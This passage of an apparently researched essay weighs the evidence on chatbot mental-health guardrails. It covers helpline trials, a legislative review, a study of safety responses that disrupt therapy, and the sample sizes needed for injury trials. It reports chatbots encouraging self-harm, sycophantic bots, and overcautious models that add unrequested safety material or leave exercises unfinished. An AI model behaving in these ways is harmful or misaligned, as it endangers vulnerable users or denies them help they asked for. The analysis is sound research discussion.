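The second trial took place on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to call. Half received a message that addressed their own reason for not calling, most often a belief that their problems weren't serious enough.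 The other half received the site's usual advice.

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second used the helpline link. The tailored message therefore made no measurable difference to whether people used the link immediately, although those who received it said they were more likely to make contact later.

The tailored prompts improved what people reported in both trials. Only the Dutch trial recorded what people did, and the prompt had no effect on that. Similarly, Nepal and colleagues cite a review that found that programs encouraging people to seek help tend to improve their attitudes but not, on average, their behavior. They also point out that people with worse symptoms are usually less willing to look for help. A guardrail that only offers a hotline may therefore be least effective for the users in the most danger.

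More encouragingly, about a third of each group in the Dutch trial used the link, although the participants had said they were reluctant. Fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers reach the helpline page. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the trial's participants had volunteered for a study. But the trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Offering such a clear choice may matter more than the wording of the advice, and a chatbot company could test this quickly.

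A crisis line may refer callers to mental health care, but not all of them go on to use it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* summarizes an American study in which 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom the hotline referred to such care went on to use it.

### What happens to users

Some randomized trials have measured how chatbots affect people, but they didn't test whether guardrails prevent injury. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell among the 210 participants. The trial evaluated the treatment as a whole, so it doesn't show what Therabot's safeguards contributed.

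Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring harm to people. Researchers assigned 3,000 people to different chatbots, and those who talked to a sycophantic one became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Making a chatbot less sycophantic is a guardrail, so this suggests that guardrails can affect users' lives outside the chat, although lower satisfaction with social interactions is much less serious than an injury.

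The experiment appears in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review the commission wrote after lawmakers sent it two chatbot bills to study. The review found "little scientific evidence supporting generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbot design and emotional harm. Most studies are small and last only days or weeks, and companies change their models so often that older results may no longer apply. A chatbot's influence is also hard to separate from everything else in a person's life.

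JCOTS did find growing evidence of correlation. In one study, researchers analyzed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10%. The conversations were real, but the researchers chose people who reported harm, so the percentages are weak evidence about typical users.

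Character.AI's limits on minors could have provided much better evidence. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, first limiting them to two hours a day, then less. Few guardrails are more drastic than taking the product away, so if guardrails have large effects on people, they should be visible here. A year later, there appears to be no published study of the teenagers who lost access, so outsiders don't know whether they felt better or worse, moved to another app or lied about their age.

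Researchers could still study whether the rule reduced harm. A user who was 17 and a half when it took effect is much like one who had just turned 18, except that only the younger one lost access. Comparing the two groups before and after November 2025 would separate the effect of the rule from other changes that autumn. Researchers could use Character.AI's records to see who left and who came back with a new birthday, but they would need surveys or medical records to find out who was harmed.

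### How guardrails could hurt people

Critics of strict guardrails worry that a safety message can interrupt something helpful. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested this with prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient describes the trauma in vivid detail and learns that the memory is painful but bearable. A therapist who soothes the patient too quickly can teach them to avoid the memory instead.

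Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions, and three other AI models graded the replies. In one scenario, a patient reliving a car crash is frozen in front of oncoming traffic. A therapist following the treatment would ask how distressed the patient feels. Alibaba's Qwen told the patient they were safe and started a breathing exercise. When another patient recalled being held hostage, Google's Gemini responded as if it were still happening and told the patient to obey the authorities on the scene.

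The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress. In routine moments, three of the four scored between 0.75 and 0.83 out of 1 on whether the reply was right for the therapy, but they scored only 0.22 to 0.33 when the patient seemed to be in imminent danger. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better, scoring 0.94 in routine moments and 0.72 when the patient seemed to be in danger.

The researchers also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the model helps someone rethink an unhelpful thought. They rewrote 29 ordinary exercises so that the person also mentioned, for example, thoughts of self-harm. Claude then added safety material in 31% of its answers, up from under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B left 29% of the exercises unfinished, up from 8%, while Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

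The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Suhas and colleagues did not compare any model with a version of itself that lacked safety training, so the models may simply be bad at exposure therapy. Only six of the 250 scenarios involved imminent danger, and the paper gives two different scores for some of them (Claude's is 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another). No clinician graded the replies, and the AI judges disagreed widely. One judge's average score for therapeutic appropriateness was 0.52, and another's was 0.90.

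Some of the grading is also debatable. If a client says they have been thinking about hurting themselves, many therapists would want to check on their safety, but the judges could mark Claude down for doing so. The findings matter most for therapy apps. Someone who describes an attack to ChatGPT may really be in danger and has no therapist present. Still, the examples make it plausible that a misplaced crisis message can do some harm.

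A guardrail can also hurt people by suddenly taking away something they rely on. JCOTS lists grief, anxiety and distress among the reactions when an update changes a chatbot's personality. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users mourned as if a partner had died, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention resources. One ChatGPT user interviewed by Eom and colleagues felt punished by a change of tone alone.

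Such changes could affect many more people on a general assistant than on a companion app. JCOTS cites a British survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. Phasing in a change and warning users seems kinder than a sudden cutoff, but nobody appears to have tested whether it is safer.

Strict guardrails may drive people to chatbots with weaker ones. In crises simulated by Liao and colleagues, companion apps produced an average of 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general models. If stricter guardrails cut a general assistant's average from 5.0 to 4.0 but drove more than about 9% of its vulnerable users to companion apps, the total number of harmful behaviors would rise.

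No one has published the share of users who switch to another chatbot when theirs becomes stricter. The effect of switching may also depend on which chatbot they leave. A teenager whom Character.AI turns away might go to ChatGPT, which would probably be an improvement. JCOTS cites a study in which general chatbots responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

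### The case for acting without proof

Supporters of strict guardrails reply that waiting for proof is dangerous, because good studies take years and chatbots already have more than a billion users. An unnecessary hotline number wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, while a death is permanent. They argue that if a guardrail has even a small chance of preventing some deaths and does little harm, it makes sense to adopt it now and study it afterward.

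JCOTS reached a similar conclusion. It acknowledged that lawmakers would be adopting "untested policy solutions", but judged that the harms people were already reporting justified legislation. It based this judgment partly on experience with social media, where it thought voluntary promises mostly failed, scientists could not answer questions quickly enough, and companies' control of the data delayed action. It also recommended reviewing the effects of any chatbot law after it passes, which would make it easier to repeal a rule that does harm.

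This argument is much stronger for some guardrails than for others. Refusing to explain a suicide method has little downside for most users, and it doesn't depend on a desperate person deciding to make a phone call. It also resembles restricting access to the means of suicide, one of the best-supported prevention measures. After Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack in 1998, deaths from paracetamol overdoses fell substantially. Withholding information is less effective than restricting pills because the user can look elsewhere, but the delay may still help someone whose crisis is brief.

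Ending the conversation is harder to defend as a precaution, because it could contribute to the death of someone who has nobody else to talk to at that hour. Rare and irreversible harm might follow from either ending the conversation or continuing it, and only evidence about what happens to users can show which risk is larger.

### A study that could measure injuries

A useful trial would compare two responses that experts consider reasonable, so that researchers don't knowingly give anyone the worse one. The refusal audit by Nepal and colleagues suggests a good pair. When a suicidal user turns down outside help, the chatbot could either repeat the referral or ask what is stopping the user and try to address it. Both groups would keep every existing safeguard, including the first referral.

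The company would ask adults to join while they are well and to let researchers link their account to hospital and death records. The first time the classifier flagged a participant for suicide risk, software would randomly choose one of the two responses and use it for that person for a year, even if the company updated the model. Researchers outside the company would publish their plan beforehand and analyze the results. An independent board would see the data as it came in and could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

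The records matter because they cover participants even after they switch chatbots. If a participant gives up on ChatGPT, moves to a companion app and is later hospitalized after self-harm, the trial would still count the injury, but a survey would probably miss it. In the Koko trial, more than half of the people in crisis never answered the follow-up questions, and those who didn't answer were somewhat more likely to be at high risk.

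The number of people needed depends on how common the injury is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people injured in the two groups. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For example, suppose 2% of flagged users would need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year, and the better response would lower this to 1.6%. The trial would then need about 17,300 people per group (7.85 × 0.0353 ÷ 0.000016).

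| Participants | Injury within a year | Rate with the worse response | Reduction to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | Hospital-treated self-harm | 2% (assumed) | 20% | 17,300 |
| Flagged users | Hospital-treated self-harm | 2% (assumed) | 10% | 73,000 |
| Flagged users | Suicide | 0.1% (assumed) | 20% | 353,000 |
| All users | Suicide | 0.009% (world average) | 20% | 3.9 million |
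| All users | Suicide | 0.009% (world average) | 1% | 1.7 billion |

A large company could run the smallest of these trials. If the classifier flagged 1 in 100 participants during the year, about 3.5 million adults would have to sign up, which is 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Getting their health records would be harder. England and the Nordic countries have national hospital data, but American records are scattered among many hospitals and insurers.

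Most users never discuss suicide with a chatbot, so even an excellent guardrail might prevent only 1% of all suicides among users. As the last row of the table shows, detecting that reduction would take more people than use ChatGPT. If the national suicide rate stays the same after a chatbot law takes effect, we will therefore learn almost nothing from it about whether the law worked.

A company could start with a much smaller trial that measures contacts with a crisis line instead of injuries. If 5% of flagged users contacted a crisis line after one response and 7% after the other, about 2,200 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The company could give each group its own link or phone number and count the contacts without reading anyone's medical records. This would not show that fewer people got hurt, but it would provide evidence from chatbots to use in place of guesses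 based on search ads.

Even the larger trial would answer the question for only one guardrail and one kind of harm. Killings are too rare to study in a trial. If one user in a million killed somebody each year, a trial would need about 350 million people per group, and police records from every country involved, to detect a 20% reduction. For violence, companies and regulators will have to rely on careful investigation of individual cases and on tests of whether the chatbot helps someone plan an attack.
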